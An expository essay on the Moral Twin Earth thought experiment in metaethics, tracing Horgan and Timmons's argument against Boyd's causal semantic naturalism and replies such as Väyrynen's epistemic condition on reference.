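# Moral Twin Earth and whether a shared conceptual role makes for shared moral concepts

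## Reference, meaning and the naturalist account of "good"

Moral Twin Earth is a thought experiment in metaethics, the study of what moral words mean and what, if anything, makes moral claims true. Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons introduced it in 1991. They imagined a distant planet whose people use "good" and "right" to guide action much as people on Earth do, but where different features of the world govern how they apply the words. They thought most readers would say that the two populations disagree about morality, and that this judgement refutes a leading theory of how "good" comes to refer to anything.

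Naturalist moral realism holds that there are objective moral facts and that they are natural facts, like the facts of chemistry or psychology. Its defenders must explain how a word like "good" comes to refer to a natural property. Horgan and Timmons attack the explanation that Richard Boyd gave in *How to be a Moral Realist* (1988), which he based largely on earlier work on words like "water".

### Concepts, reference and metasemantics

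A word's reference, or referent, is the thing or property it picks out. "Hesperus" was an ancient name for the evening star and "Phosphorus" for the morning star, and both turned out to refer to the planet Venus. Yet an astronomer who knew that Hesperus is Hesperus could have been astonished to learn that Hesperus is Phosphorus. Philosophers explain her surprise by saying that she had two concepts. A concept is a component of thought, and two concepts can pick out the same thing. General terms can also apply to the same things without being synonyms. Hilary Putnam (1973), in *Meaning and Reference*, cites the stock example of "creature with a heart" and "creature with a kidney", which apply to the same animals.

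"Meaning" sometimes stands for the concept a word expresses and sometimes for what the word refers to. A fair amount of the dispute about Moral Twin Earth depends on which of the two is at issue.

A metasemantic theory explains what makes a word or concept have the meaning and reference it has. For example, it explains why "Hesperus" refers to Venus rather than to Mars or nothing at all, whereas the fact that it refers to Venus belongs to semantics. Tristram McPherson's *Semantic Challenges to Normative Realism* distinguishes two problems for such a theory. The problem of semantic access is to explain how using the concept "ought" enables people to think about obligations, as using "cat" enables them to think about cats. The problem of epistemic access is to explain how people who use the concept sometimes come to know something about obligations. Pekka Väyrynen's definition of a metasemantics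 in *A Simple Escape from Moral Twin Earth* also requires the theory to predict what moral terms would refer to in various possible scenarios, including ones that never happen. We can therefore test a theory with a thought experiment, by describing a community, working out from the theory what the community's words refer to, and checking the result against what competent speakers are inclined to say.

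### Moore's open question and the case of water

A definition would solve both access problems. If "right" simply meant "maximizing pleasure", then whatever explains how people think and know about pleasure would also explain how they think and know about rightness. G. E. Moore argued in *Principia Ethica* (1903) that no such definition exists. On McPherson's reading, the argument compares two questions. "Is pleasure pleasant?" is closed, meaning that anyone who understands it cannot doubt the answer. "Is pleasure good?" is open, since people who understand every word of it, including philosophers, have doubted the answer. So "good" and "pleasant" cannot mean the same thing, and Moore thought the test would rule out any other naturalistic definition too, including complicated ones such as "the object of a desired desire". He concluded that goodness is not a natural property.

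That last step is too quick, as chemistry shows. "Is water H2O?" is open in Moore's sense, since a person can be fully competent with both terms and still wonder. Heimir Geirsson (2005), in *Moral Twin-Earth and Semantic Moral Realism*, points out that it took substantial research to discover the composition of water, so it would be a mistake to call "water is H2O" true in virtue of the meaning of the words. It is still true. An open question shows that there are two concepts, but two concepts can refer to a single property, as "Hesperus" and "Phosphorus" refer to a single planet. A naturalist can therefore accept everything Moore said about definitions and still hold that goodness is a natural property, one that people would have to identify by inquiry.

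The drawback is that a definition can no longer explain our access to the property "good" refers to. Something else has to connect the word with the property, and by the 1970s philosophers of language had a candidate.

### Putnam's Twin Earth

On the older, descriptive view, a name refers to whatever fits the description speakers associate with it. If "Thales" means "the Greek philosopher who held that all is water", then the name refers to whoever held that, and it becomes a necessary truth that Thales held it, which seems wrong. On the causal theory, as Geirsson explains it, someone first gives the name to a person, and later speakers pick it up intending to use it for the same person. The name refers to Thales through this chain of speakers, even if he never held that all is water.

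Putnam made a parallel case for words for substances. He attacked a pair of assumptions that philosophers had held together without argument. The first is that being in the right psychological state is enough to know what a term means. The second is that a term's meaning fixes its extension, the set of things it applies to.

Putnam imagines a planet, Twin Earth, that is almost exactly like Earth and even has English speakers. The liquid they call "water", however, is not H2O but a liquid with a long chemical formula that he shortens to XYZ. At normal temperatures and pressures nobody can tell the two liquids apart, and XYZ fills Twin Earth's lakes and falls as rain. Visitors from Earth at first suppose that "water" means the same in both places. When they find out what the liquid is, they correct themselves in a report home: "On Twin Earth the word 'water' means XYZ." Visitors from Twin Earth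 would likewise report that on Earth the word "water" means H2O.

Suppose a visitor says the liquid in her own glass is "water" and a twin denies it. The two appear to disagree, but they are using the word for different liquids, so both could be right. Their dispute is verbal, as Putnam's description of the case predicts.

Next he considers 1750, when no chemist on either planet could have distinguished the liquids. He stipulates that a typical speaker on Earth and one on Twin Earth have the same beliefs, feelings and interior monologue. Even so, he says, the word had the extension H2O on Earth and XYZ on Twin Earth, just as it does today. If that is right, a speaker's psychological state does not by itself determine what the word applies to.

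Putnam argues that this was already so in 1750 by looking at how people explain a word like "water". Someone who points to a glass and says "this liquid is called water" assumes that it is the same liquid as most of what her community calls water, and she would withdraw the explanation if the glass turned out to hold gin. But what counts as the same liquid is a theoretical question that may take any amount of science to answer. An Englishman of 1750 who applied "water" to XYZ would therefore have made a mistake, and his successors could discover it without having changed the meaning of the word.

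A technical point follows, which Horgan and Timmons later write into their target. There are two ways to extend the explanation to other possible worlds:

- In any world W, a thing is water if and only if it is the same liquid as the stuff pointed to in W.
- In any world W, a thing is water if and only if it is the same liquid as the stuff pointed to in the actual world.

On the first reading, XYZ would be water in a world where XYZ filled the lakes. Putnam defends the second reading, on which water is H2O in every world and the XYZ in those lakes is only called "water". This makes "water" what Saul Kripke calls a rigid designator, a term that refers to the same thing in every possible world in which it refers to anything.

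Putnam also observes that speakers need not be able to recognize what their words refer to. He says he cannot tell an elm from a beech, but his word "elm" still refers to elms because he relies on other members of his community who can tell them apart.

### Boyd's definition and the cluster of human goods

Boyd agrees that causal connections fix reference but changes which connections matter. Kripke and Putnam say more about how a term gets its reference than about the chain that preserves it. For Boyd, reference depends on the continuing interaction between a kind and people's beliefs about it. He writes that, roughly and leaving aside degenerate cases, a term *t* refers to a kind or property *k* if and only if there are causal mechanisms "whose tendency is to bring it about, over time," that what people say with *t* is approximately true of *k*. *The Intrapersonal Normative Twin Earth Argument*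 (2024) puts this more plainly, saying that the beliefs people express with the term tend to become truer of the property because of their interactions with it.

The mechanisms are ordinary. People have procedures for recognizing *k* that work at least in the easy cases. They teach one another roughly true things about *k*, and they defer to those who know more, as Putnam does about elms. Boyd says that when these mechanisms are in place, the properties of *k* regulate the use of *t*. Later writers call this relation causal regulation. It requires *k* not only to make people utter *t* but also to move their beliefs towards the truth about *k*, and this second condition matters for whether the twins' word really has a different referent.

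The definition allows people to refer to things despite serious errors in their beliefs. Newtonians were massively wrong about space and time but still referred to mass and energy. Biologists before Darwin held false religious beliefs about species but still referred to species. Likewise, two communities can define a term differently and refer to the same property. This appeals to moral realists because cultures differ profoundly over what is good. On Boyd's account, these differences don't show that each culture has its own subject matter, as a critic may infer, so long as the same property regulates the word "good" in each culture.

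To explain which property "good" refers to, Boyd draws on a kind of property that he finds throughout the life sciences and illustrates with health. A healthy body has many features that tend to occur together, because some of them favour the others or because underlying processes maintain them all. Boyd calls this homeostasis. Such a cluster can't be defined by necessary and sufficient conditions. Research has to establish which features belong to it, and some borderline cases have no answer even given all the facts.

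On this proposal, goodness is a cluster of things that satisfy important human needs. Some of these needs are physical or medical, while others are psychological and social and probably include love and friendship, cooperation, control over one's own life, art and intellectual life, and physical recreation. These goods support one another when people enjoy them in balance, and social arrangements such as mutual respect, political democracy and access to education help to unify them. The definition of goodness includes these arrangements as well as the goods. An action, policy or character trait is good to the extent that it fosters the goods or strengthens whatever unifies them. People learn about the cluster partly through social experiments that nobody planned as such. Boyd argues that no one could have understood what democracy contributes to the rest of the cluster until the first limited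 democracies existed.

Boyd still has to show that this cluster regulates the word "good". His main evidence is that considerations of human well-being significantly influence what people call good, and that translators identify a foreign language's moral vocabulary by looking for talk of human goods and harms. He also considers an objection that philosophers often trace to Marx. When people in the sixteenth century spoke of the divine right of kings, the well-being of kings and aristocrats surely regulated their talk of rights. Boyd accepts the history but replies that the doctrine could serve the powerful only because talk of rights was connected, often enough, with the real needs of everyone else. This reply makes some link between moral language and human needs hard to deny, but it does not establish that a single cluster regulates "good" in every culture. Boyd himself calls his claim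 about "good" a complex and controversial hypothesis, and his stated aim is to make moral realism plausible.

Boyd's view bears directly on the twins because it implies that nothing about the meaning of "good" guarantees that a person who judges something good has a reason to pursue it. He says there could be nonhuman thinkers who understood the facts about goodness and were entirely indifferent to them. Among humans the link is psychological and depends on sympathy, through which people both learn how others are faring and come to care. So the use of "good" in deciding, advising and blaming helps determine what the word refers to only insofar as it is part of the mechanisms that make people's beliefs about the cluster more accurate.

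### Causal semantic naturalism

Horgan and Timmons (1996) condense this account in *From Moral Realism to Moral Relativism in One Easy Step*. They first attribute to Boyd the claim that, for each moral term, exactly one natural property causally regulates how humans use it. They then build on this claim to state the thesis they mean to refute, which they call causal semantic naturalism. It holds that every moral term rigidly designates "the natural property N that uniquely causally regulates" its use by humans. On this thesis, "good" works like "water", with the regulating property in the place of H2O. The quoted wording comes from their original 1991 paper, which Janice Dowell (2014) quotes in *The Metaethical Insignificance of Moral Twin Earth*.

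The sentence is an adequate summary of Boyd, but it simplifies his view in several ways. He discusses only "good", and sets obligation and justice aside as derivative notions, whereas the thesis covers every moral term. The word "uniquely" could suggest that nothing else has much effect on usage, but Boyd says that the regulation "need not be nearly perfect" and that other considerations, some of them profoundly false, also influence what people call good. He does require that the use of the word give people significant epistemic access to one property and not to others. The letter N also suggests something more sharply defined than a cluster with vague edges. In an addendum, Boyd treats the cluster somewhat like a biological species, in that its defining features can change over time or from place to place while it remains the same cluster.

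Horgan and Timmons add rigidity to Boyd's account themselves, because the analogy with "water" seems to require it. They concede in a footnote that Boyd may not intend it, and say that the view deserves examination whoever holds it. This concession does little to weaken their argument, because rigidity concerns what a word refers to when its users talk about other possible worlds, and the twins live on another planet. The argument needs Boyd's claim that a community's reference depends on whatever regulates that community's use. Boyd states his thesis only for humans, but his definition has no such restriction, and it applies equally well to a population elsewhere whose use of "good" is regulated by a different property.

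## The Moral Twin Earth argument, premise by premise

R. M. Hare told a story of this kind almost forty years before Horgan and Timmons, in *The Language of Morals* (1952). A missionary lands on an island of cannibals and learns from his grammar book that their word for "good" happens to be "good". The cannibals use it as their most general term of praise, but they praise bold people who collect more scalps than average, while he praises the meek and gentle. Hare thought both sides would see that they disagree about what sort of person to admire. If the word instead got its meaning from the people each side applies it to, "good" would mean something like "gentle" to the missionary and "fierce" to the cannibals, and they would have nothing to disagree about, since a person can be fierce and not gentle. Hare concluded that commending is the primary part of the meaning of "good" and that the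 features people commend are secondary.

Hare was arguing against definitions of "good", since nobody had yet proposed a causal theory of reference. In *The Moral Problem* (1994), three years after Horgan and Timmons's first paper, Michael Smith turned a similar story against the causal theory. In the passage that Dowell quotes, Smith imagines that we come across another community that uses "right" in a practice much like moral practice. He points out that we can't assume that the same property causes their use of the word and ours. If the properties differ, the causal theory conflicts with what he calls a platitude about "right", that when A says an act is right and B says it is not, A and B disagree. Sayre-McCord (1997), in *'Good' On Twin Earth*, finds roughly the same argument in Simon Blackburn's essay "Just Causes".

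Smith doesn't specify which properties are at work in the other community. Horgan and Timmons do.

### What the twins share with us, and how they differ

Moral Twin Earth has the same geography and natural surroundings as Earth, and the people of the twin United States speak a language that sounds like English. They have the words "good", "bad", "right" and "wrong", and Horgan and Timmons stipulate what they do with them:

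- They evaluate actions, persons and institutions.
- They reason about what bears on people's well-being.
- They are normally disposed to act in line with their judgements about what is "good" and "right".
- They normally treat these judgements as especially important in deciding what to do, and in most cases as overriding.

In *Moral Kombat*, Elliott and Isserow quote a later version in which Horgan and Timmons call these the "formal marks" of moral vocabulary and practice. The list nearly describes practical role, the part a moral concept plays in deciding, intending, blaming and advising. Visitors from Earth who noticed all this would be strongly inclined to translate the words as moral terms. According to *A Simple Escape from Moral Twin Earth*, Horgan and Timmons also stipulate that both populations use the same reliable methods of moral inquiry, equally properly and thoroughly, so the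 twins are not just careless.

Different properties causally regulate the two populations' moral words. On Earth, it is a consequentialist property (one that depends on an act's results), such as producing the most happiness overall. On Moral Twin Earth, it is a deontological property, such as conforming to duties and prohibitions that hold even when breaking them would have better results.

Horgan and Timmons pick out these properties indirectly, as the ones whose essence a moral theory captures. They call the theory for Earth Tc and the theory for Moral Twin Earth Td. The idea comes from David Brink, another naturalist realist, whose view they combine with Boyd's. Brink holds that moral properties are functional, meaning that each is defined by its role. To find the role, we start with the theory people would reach by adjusting their principles and particular judgements to one another until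 everything fits, a process called reflective equilibrium. We then write that theory as one long sentence and replace each moral word with a variable. Rightness is the property of having whatever feature fills the place of "right" in the sentence. If the theory connects its moral words with enough non-moral facts, this picks out a single property, and Td will pick out a different one from Tc. Horgan and Timmons don't believe all humans would converge on one theory, but they grant the realist this convergence and argue that the view fails anyway.

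They also explain why the two populations differ. As Freiman (2014) reports in *Goodness and Moral Twin Earth*, the explanation is a species-wide difference in temperament. The twins feel guilt more intensely than we do and sympathy less intensely. This fits the role Boyd gives sympathy in moral learning, since a different property could plausibly come to regulate the moral words of a less sympathetic species.

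The description of the twins' words needs repair. Horgan and Timmons write that the twins use the terms "good" and "right", and Smith writes that his community uses the word "right". Dowell objects that linguists usually count words by their meanings, so the "bank" that holds money and the "bank" beside a river are two words. If the twins use our word "right", then their word has our meaning by stipulation. If a different property also regulates their use of it, the causal theory is already false, whether or not we judge that the twins disagree with us. A defender of the causal theory can reply that anyone who stipulates that the word is the same also stipulates that the same property regulates it. Dowell thinks Hare's story has a similar flaw.

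She solves this by calling the twins' words "G", "B", "R" and "W". "R" looks and sounds just like "right", and the twins use it in much the way we use "right", but the label leaves open whether it means the same. The case then no longer assumes what it is supposed to show.

### One killing and two true sentences

Suppose killing one innocent person would save several others and would produce more happiness overall than anything else the agent could do. An Earthling says, "The killing is right." A twin who knows the same facts says, "The killing is not R."

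Let C be the consequentialist property that regulates "right" on Earth, and D the deontological property that regulates "R" on Moral Twin Earth. According to causal semantic naturalism, each word refers to the property that regulates it. So:

- "The killing is right", said by the Earthling, is true if and only if the killing has C.
- "The killing is not R", said by the twin, is true if and only if the killing lacks D.

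The killing has C, because nothing else would produce as much happiness. It lacks D, because Td prohibits killing the innocent. Both sentences are therefore true, and the twin could accept what the Earthling said without giving up anything she believes. Calling the killing "right and not R" would be no more contradictory than calling a drink cold and not sweet. The planet where the killing takes place makes no difference, because the speaker's language determines which property is in question.

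So the causal theory implies that this is a verbal dispute. Horgan and Timmons regard this as a form of relativism that Boyd and Brink did not want. Relativists about morality usually say that people share a concept but apply it relative to different standards. If Jones says "The national president is a crook" and Smith denies it, both can be right if they are talking about the presidents of different nations. The causal theory instead leads to what Horgan and Timmons call conceptual relativism, on which the two groups' words differ so much in meaning that neither group can translate the other's. They call such a view chauvinistic when it ties a word's meaning so tightly to one group's usage that it rules out real disagreements.

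### The argument in steps

Critics have attacked almost every part of the argument, so it helps to have the parts laid out:

1. Moral Twin Earth is possible.
2. If the causal theory is true, "right" and "R" refer to different properties, and so differ in meaning.
3. Competent speakers judge that the Earthling and the twin really disagree about the killing, and that "right" and "R" mean the same.
4. Such judgements are good evidence about what words mean.
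5. Two people can't really disagree in an exchange like this unless they mean the same by their words.
6. So the causal theory is false.

For premise 1, Horgan and Timmons need only describe the case coherently. In 1996 they gave another version, in which the Martians' reflective equilibrium would lead to Td and ours to Tc, stipulating at the outset that the Martians' moral vocabulary is intertranslatable with ours. They then say that this scenario is perfectly cogent according to common sense, whereas Boyd and Brink have to call it impossible. The argument is valid, but it builds the disputed judgement about meaning into the description of the case, so anyone who would have resisted the judgement will resist the description instead. The version with the twins is a fairer test, at least with Dowell's labels.

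Horgan and Timmons think this kind of situation may also exist on Earth. Putnam once described an extreme disagreement with a colleague, whom they identify as Robert Nozick, who held that all government spending on welfare is morally impermissible and that even public schools are wrong. Both men had thought hard about their views, and more reflection seemed unlikely to make them agree. If different properties regulate their moral words, the causal theory implies that they meant different things and didn't really disagree, which is hard to believe. This example is probably weaker than Moral Twin Earth. Boyd's causal regulation works through a whole community, and Putnam and Nozick belonged to the same one. A defender can therefore say that a single property regulates "wrong" in their shared language and that at least one of them was mistaken about it. This reply is harder to make about Moral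 Twin Earth, because its inhabitants have no contact with us.

The last clause of premise 2, "and so differ in meaning", depends on the assumption, which McPherson brings out, that words with different referents differ in meaning. Some words don't fit this assumption. "Now", for example, has the same meaning whenever anyone says it but refers to a different time on each occasion. If "right" worked like this, it could mean the same on both planets and still refer to C here and to D there. But a realist who wants moral facts to hold for everyone can't accept that. As Freiman puts it, the twins would then be talking about what is right *for them*, and a single moral judgement could be true for us and false for them. So the assumption is fair against the realists Horgan and Timmons are arguing with, though a relativist could reject it.

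Premise 3 is a claim about what people would say. Horgan and Timmons conducted no survey, but submit that it is "by far the more natural mode of description" to say that we and the twins differ in moral belief and theory, not in meaning. To support premise 4, they compare such judgements to speakers' judgements about grammar. Speakers can tell that a sentence is ungrammatical without knowing the rule it breaks, and linguists build theories of syntax on these reactions. Horgan and Timmons likewise treat judgements about meaning as empirical evidence, defeasible but often very powerful. Dowell's main objection is to premise 4.

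Premise 3 contains two judgements, that "right" and "R" mean the same and that the parties disagree. The first, if made directly, is evidence against the causal theory without premise 5, but the second, which is all Smith relies on, counts against the theory only if disagreement requires shared meaning, as premise 5 says. Geirsson therefore presents the second as a separate supporting argument: if the words differed in meaning, we and the twins could not genuinely disagree, but we can, so the words don't differ in meaning. Refuting premise 5 would not undermine the direct judgement about meaning, but that judgement would be much less persuasive alone, because people are usually surer that two speakers disagree than that two words from different languages are synonymous.

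### The contrast with "water"

Putnam's case serves as a control for the judgement about the twins. Without it, a defender of the causal theory could attribute that judgement to habit, since people expect familiar-sounding words to have their familiar meanings and may wrongly carry this expectation over to another planet. But "water" also sounds the same on both planets, and readers readily accept that its reference differs. So habit isn't enough to explain the judgement about "R".

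Freiman describes how the two disputes would go once everyone knew the facts. The dispute about "water" would end. But an Earthling who thinks we should maximize happiness would still think so after learning that a deontological property regulates "R". She would say that the twins are wrong about morality, and they would say the same of her. Timmons treated this difference as a test. If moral words worked like "water", both groups should come to see further debate as foolish, and it seems clear that they would not.

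As Sayre-McCord explains, Horgan and Timmons revive Moore's open question in a revised form. Suppose we know that some property, such as pleasure, causally regulates our use of "good". On the causal theory, this should settle what "good" refers to, just as learning that H2O regulates our use of "water" settles what "water" refers to. Yet a competent speaker can grant that pleasure regulates our use of "good" and still ask whether pleasure is good. Because the question stays open even given the kind of information that settles the question about water, Horgan and Timmons take its openness as evidence about reference and not just about concepts.

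Elliott and Isserow describe a contrasting case, in which people call an action "right" only if it involves significant cardiovascular activity, call going to the gym "permissible", and claim that regularly doing what is "obligatory" builds muscle and lengthens life. We would conclude that they were talking about exercise. If one of them denied that giving to charity is "obligatory", we would hardly accuse him of a moral error. So whether readers translate "right" as a moral word depends partly on how the speakers use it.

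### From causal regulation to practical role

The premises above support the conclusion that a natural property does not become the referent of "right" simply by regulating how people use the word. Horgan and Timmons also suggest that the meaning of a moral word reflects its action-guiding role in a community. In Sayre-McCord's presentation, this suggestion can draw on another feature of the case. Suppose that pleasure regulates our word "good". The twins may well have a word that refers to pleasure, and the causal theory seems to make it the right translation of "good". But nobody would translate it that way if pleasure doesn't guide action on their planet as goodness does on ours. By contrast, we accept "right" as a translation of "R", which has the same role as our word though a different property regulates its use.

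This is decent evidence that role matters, but it does not show that role determines meaning, because the twins share other things with us that could be producing the judgement. Elliott and Isserow, for instance, take the two planets to count similar actions, people and institutions as "right" and "good". Readers may recognize a moral word by this overlap rather than by its role in deliberation. Ruling this out would require a case with the same practical role but without the overlap. Hare's example partly provides one, since the missionary and the cannibals admire opposite kinds of people. But they are all human, and a single pair of communities could not establish that sharing a practical role is always enough for sharing a meaning.

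One can also accept the negative conclusion and keep a form of causal regulation. Sayre-McCord proposes that moral words refer to moral kinds, which are groupings that matter to moral theory, whether or not any science recognizes them. Instances of a kind causally influence what people call good, but moral theory, not natural science, determines which things belong to the same kind. Two communities then mean the same by "good" if and only if the same moral kind appropriately regulates their use, and this can happen even when they are responding to things of radically different natural kinds. He believes that this view avoids the argument altogether. Even if he is wrong about that, his proposal shows that one can give up the comparison with "water" without accepting that practical role fixes meaning.

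The largest gap is between meaning and reference. Even if a shared role guarantees a shared concept, it may not determine which property the concept picks out. McPherson suggests, on the anti-realist's behalf, that a shared function in deliberation and criticism is enough to make us judge that people disagree but not enough to fix a unique referent.

Horgan and Timmons argue for something similar by comparing moral words with words for mental states. Imagine Martians whose minds are organized like ours but who are made of silicon. We would ordinarily say that they have beliefs and desires, so a theory that identifies belief with a state of human neurons is chauvinistic. A better theory defines belief by its role in everyday psychology, which we and the Martians share. Horgan and Timmons doubt that "right" can be defined in a similar way, by platitudes that everyone who understands the word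 accepts, because they find these too thin to settle what it refers to. Some are formal, such as the principle that if an act is wrong, all things considered, then one ought not to do it. Others have more substance, such as the claim that right acts contribute in some way to human flourishing or express equal concern and respect. But a consequentialist and a deontologist can each accept the whole list, so it doesn't determine whether "right" refers to C or to D.

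A naturalist who accepts this reasoning faces a dilemma. If she builds a specific moral theory into the meaning of "right", people with a different theory mean something else by it, and the disagreement with the twins disappears. If she leaves the theory out, the word has no determinate referent. Horgan and Timmons say shipwreck is "probably inevitable, on one shore or the other".

### Moral judgement without description

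Horgan and Timmons conclude that philosophers should stop looking for the property. In their 1996 paper, they recommend some form of moral irrealism, which denies that there are objective moral facts or properties for moral words to describe. Moral Twin Earth alone doesn't establish this because, as McPherson notes, such a case can be used against only one realist theory of reference at a time. But Horgan and Timmons believe the same method will work against virtually any naturalist version, and in 2009 they applied it to one that defines moral words by their place in common-sense morality.

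In *Troubles on moral twin earth*, Horgan and Timmons (1992) also argue against realists who reject naturalism. Nearly everyone agrees that the moral supervenes on the non-moral, so two acts can't differ morally unless they also differ in some other way. This would be easy to explain if goodness were simply a natural property. Horgan and Timmons argue that every objective relation of supervenience ought to have an explanation, and that no realist can explain this one. Their demand for an explanation revives J. L. Mackie's complaint that objective moral facts would be metaphysically queer.

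Sayre-McCord describes Horgan and Timmons as defending noncognitivism, the view that moral words have an expressive or directive role and don't refer to properties. Their later position in *Nondescriptivist Cognitivism* (2000) is more unusual, because it treats moral judgements as genuine beliefs. On their account, a belief is a kind of commitment. Someone who believes that the agent will kill one person to save the others is committed to things being that way. Believing that he ought to do it is a different kind of commitment towards the same possible event, and it doesn't represent the event as having a further property, rightness.

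This makes the exchange over the killing easy to explain. The Earthling is committed to the agent's killing the one, the twin is committed to his refraining, and these commitments conflict whatever regulates "right" and "R". The two words mean the same because they express the same kind of commitment. They don't have to refer to the same property, so the difference between C and D isn't a problem.

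The view has its own difficulty, the Frege–Geach problem. The problem arises for arguments such as "If lying is wrong, getting your brother to lie is wrong; lying is wrong; so getting your brother to lie is wrong." This argument is plainly valid, which requires "wrong" to mean the same thing throughout. But someone who asserts only the first premise has expressed no commitment against lying. If the meaning of "wrong" consists in the commitment it expresses, it is unclear what the word contributes there. A realist can easily answer that "wrong" refers to the same property in every line. Horgan and Timmons concede that irrealists face obstacles in explaining how moral language works, but believe irrealists can overcome them.

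## Whether the causal theory really gives the twins different referents

Horgan and Timmons's argument works only if the causal theory assigns "right" and "R" different referents. They ensure this by stipulating that C regulates our word and D regulates the twins'. A defender of Boyd might reply that C regulates the moral words of both humans and Martians, and that the Martians would fail to discover this however well they reasoned. To rule this out, Horgan and Timmons stipulate in a note to the 1996 version that the properties described by each population's theory do not regulate the other population's words.

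In Boyd's sense, however, a property regulates a word only if it moves people's beliefs towards the truth about that property. Several naturalists argue that the case looks different once we ask how D could do this to the twins' beliefs.

### Two properties on both planets

In Putnam's story, nobody on Earth has had contact with XYZ, and nobody on Twin Earth has had contact with H2O. But acts on both planets have the properties C and D. Returning a lost wallet, for example, usually makes people happier overall than keeping it, and it also conforms to duty. Since people on both planets approve of such acts, both properties have some causal connection with both moral vocabularies.

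*A Simple Escape from Moral Twin Earth* cites a point from Laurence, Margolis and Dawson's *Moral Realism and Twin Earth* (1999) about "water". If Putnam's planet had contained both H2O and XYZ, and H2O had played the same roles there as on Earth, no one would say that "water" referred there to XYZ and not to H2O. Kavetski (2023), in *Uma defesa do Argumento da Terra gêmea Moral*, counts the three among critics who think that Horgan and Timmons's argument fails because it depends on a close similarity to Putnam's that it lacks.

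The objection somewhat weakens Putnam's case as a control. The two cases differ both in the kind of word involved and in whether the rival property is present, and either difference could explain why readers react differently. But it doesn't follow that the twins' word refers to C. By stipulation the twins inquire as properly and thoroughly as we do, so they haven't overlooked C. They know which acts produce the most happiness, and they still refuse to call some of them "R". A closer parallel would be someone on the mixed planet who could tell the liquids apart and firmly refused to call H2O "water". It is much less obvious that her word would refer to H2O.

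Causal contact with a property is therefore not enough to make it a term's referent, so the causal theory needs some other way to determine whether the term refers to C or D.

### The epistemic condition on reference

Boyd's requirement that people's beliefs tend towards the truth supplies one. Väyrynen calls it an epistemic condition on reference and thinks discussions of Moral Twin Earth usually neglect it. Roughly, "good" refers to moral goodness only if at least some people, in ordinary circumstances, are fairly reliable at finding out what is morally good and use the word to say so.

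A property can influence how people use a word without meeting this condition. A chairman's mood might affect which proposals his committee calls "good". But this doesn't make the committee's beliefs about good proposals more accurate as beliefs about his mood, so "good" doesn't refer to his mood. A tendency towards the truth can also go unseen for a long time if self-interest or other biases hold it back.

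The condition has some independent support. Boyd thinks it helps explain why theories succeed in their predictions and explanations, since it connects what scientists' terms refer to with their ability to learn about it. Väyrynen also mentions Dickie's idea that if a body of justified beliefs is about something, the beliefs can fail to match it only through some kind of bad luck. He claims that Boyd's theory always contained the condition, and so was never vulnerable to the Moral Twin Earth objection, but he doesn't claim to settle whether the condition is correct.

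### Convergence and divergence

Väyrynen's argument concerns "good" and the twins' corresponding word, "G". He asks what happens as both communities keep reasoning about morality. He assumes that C and D don't belong to exactly the same acts, and he sets aside changes that happen by luck.

Suppose the communities converge, whether because our use of "good" moves towards D, the twins' use of "G" moves towards C, or both move towards some other property. If both communities keep getting closer to the truth, the same property was very likely regulating both words, and the two sides had competing views about it. Boyd explains past disagreements about slavery and the divine right of kings in much this way. If the same property regulates both words, the causal theory implies that "good" and "G" have the same referent, which is what Horgan and Timmons say readers judge.

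The objection therefore needs communities that stay apart even when nothing distorts their reasoning. Boyd's theory does allow their words to have different referents. But a moral realist must add that at most one of the communities is on the way to the truth about moral goodness, and Väyrynen argues that this difference needs a source. The two communities can't be alike in all of the following ways:

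- The word plays the same practical role in both.
- Both start with beliefs about goodness that are accurate enough for further reasoning to improve them.
- Both use roughly equally reliable methods of moral reasoning, and use them equally properly.

If the practical roles differ, the judgement that we and the twins disagree loses its main support, because Horgan and Timmons rely heavily on the shared role to produce it.

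Suppose instead that the starting beliefs differ in accuracy. One community must then begin with so many false beliefs about goodness that reliable reasoning doesn't correct them. But because the two communities deal with acts that have both C and D, we should expect their starting beliefs to overlap considerably. So we have to imagine people who share many of our true beliefs, reason as reliably as we do, have no bias or bad luck, and yet get further and further from the truth about the property we are discussing. Väyrynen finds it unclear what we are supposed to imagine, and says we shouldn't trust our intuitions about it.

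The remaining possibility is that one community's methods are unreliable about goodness. The methods may be unsuitable for any moral question, in which case it is doubtful that the community is reasoning about matters like how to care for one another effectively. Or the community may use the same method as we do, perhaps reflective equilibrium, but reliably approach truths about something else, which Väyrynen calls "quoodness".

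Väyrynen concludes that, whichever similarity fails, it is no longer clear that the two words have the same referent, and the objection depends on this being clear.

Horgan and Timmons's stipulation about methods doesn't remove the difficulty, because a reliable method must be reliable about something in particular. If the methods are reliable about moral goodness, communities with decent starting beliefs should converge. If each community's methods are reliable only about the property that regulates its own word, the twins are inquiring into D, and Väyrynen can say that D is quoodness.

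### Acts that have both properties

A referee gave Väyrynen a case that seems to fit neither description. Suppose that giving money to distant strangers has both C and D, but that at first neither community calls it good. Over time, both come to call it good. Both have improved in the same way, so both seem to meet the epistemic condition. But they still differ about acts that have only one of the properties, such as killing one person to save several. Boyd's theory therefore still allows their words to have different referents, although readers are supposed to judge that the referent is the same.

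Väyrynen replies that this is divergence after all. At least one community is wrong about acts that have only one of the properties. Something must have prevented moral goodness from regulating that community's word, and the argument about the three similarities applies again.

This reply may seem to make the epistemic condition too strict, since people can refer to a thing without being on the way to the whole truth about it. Väyrynen answers that the communities disagree even about giving to strangers. We would say giving to strangers wouldn't be good if it had D without C, and the twins would say it wouldn't be good if it had C without D. He regards these as first-order moral claims, like "Kicking dogs wouldn't be bad if it didn't cause pain and suffering." So at least one community misses some of the truth even about acts that both call good.

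He then adds that such differences are most naturally seen as competing theories of the same property. That seems right, but it fits badly with his main argument. These differences persist however long the communities reason, and he holds that sameness of reference is unclear in such cases. If it is still natural to see the two sides as having competing theories of one property, the judgement that Horgan and Timmons rely on has survived the divergence.

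Väyrynen mentions another possibility, from Boyd's later work. If the two communities' views developed towards incommensurable ways of achieving goods like human flourishing, "good" might partially denote each version of the good. On that view, there may be no simple answer to whether the words have the same referent.

### Whether an unclear judgement is enough

Väyrynen doesn't need to show that the twins refer to something else. Horgan and Timmons's argument requires a clear judgement that conflicts with the causal theory, so it fails if the judgement is unclear wherever the theory assigns different referents. This is a fair standard, but I doubt that the judgement is unclear in all those cases.

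Part of the difficulty comes from how Väyrynen describes the two communities. He asks which one is approaching the truth about moral goodness. Horgan and Timmons describe communities that reason equally carefully and arrive at different theories, and they leave open which, if either, is right. Väyrynen is entitled to work out what a realist would have to say about these communities. But readers made their judgement about Horgan and Timmons's neutral description, and many will still make it after learning that the realist's description is hard to imagine.

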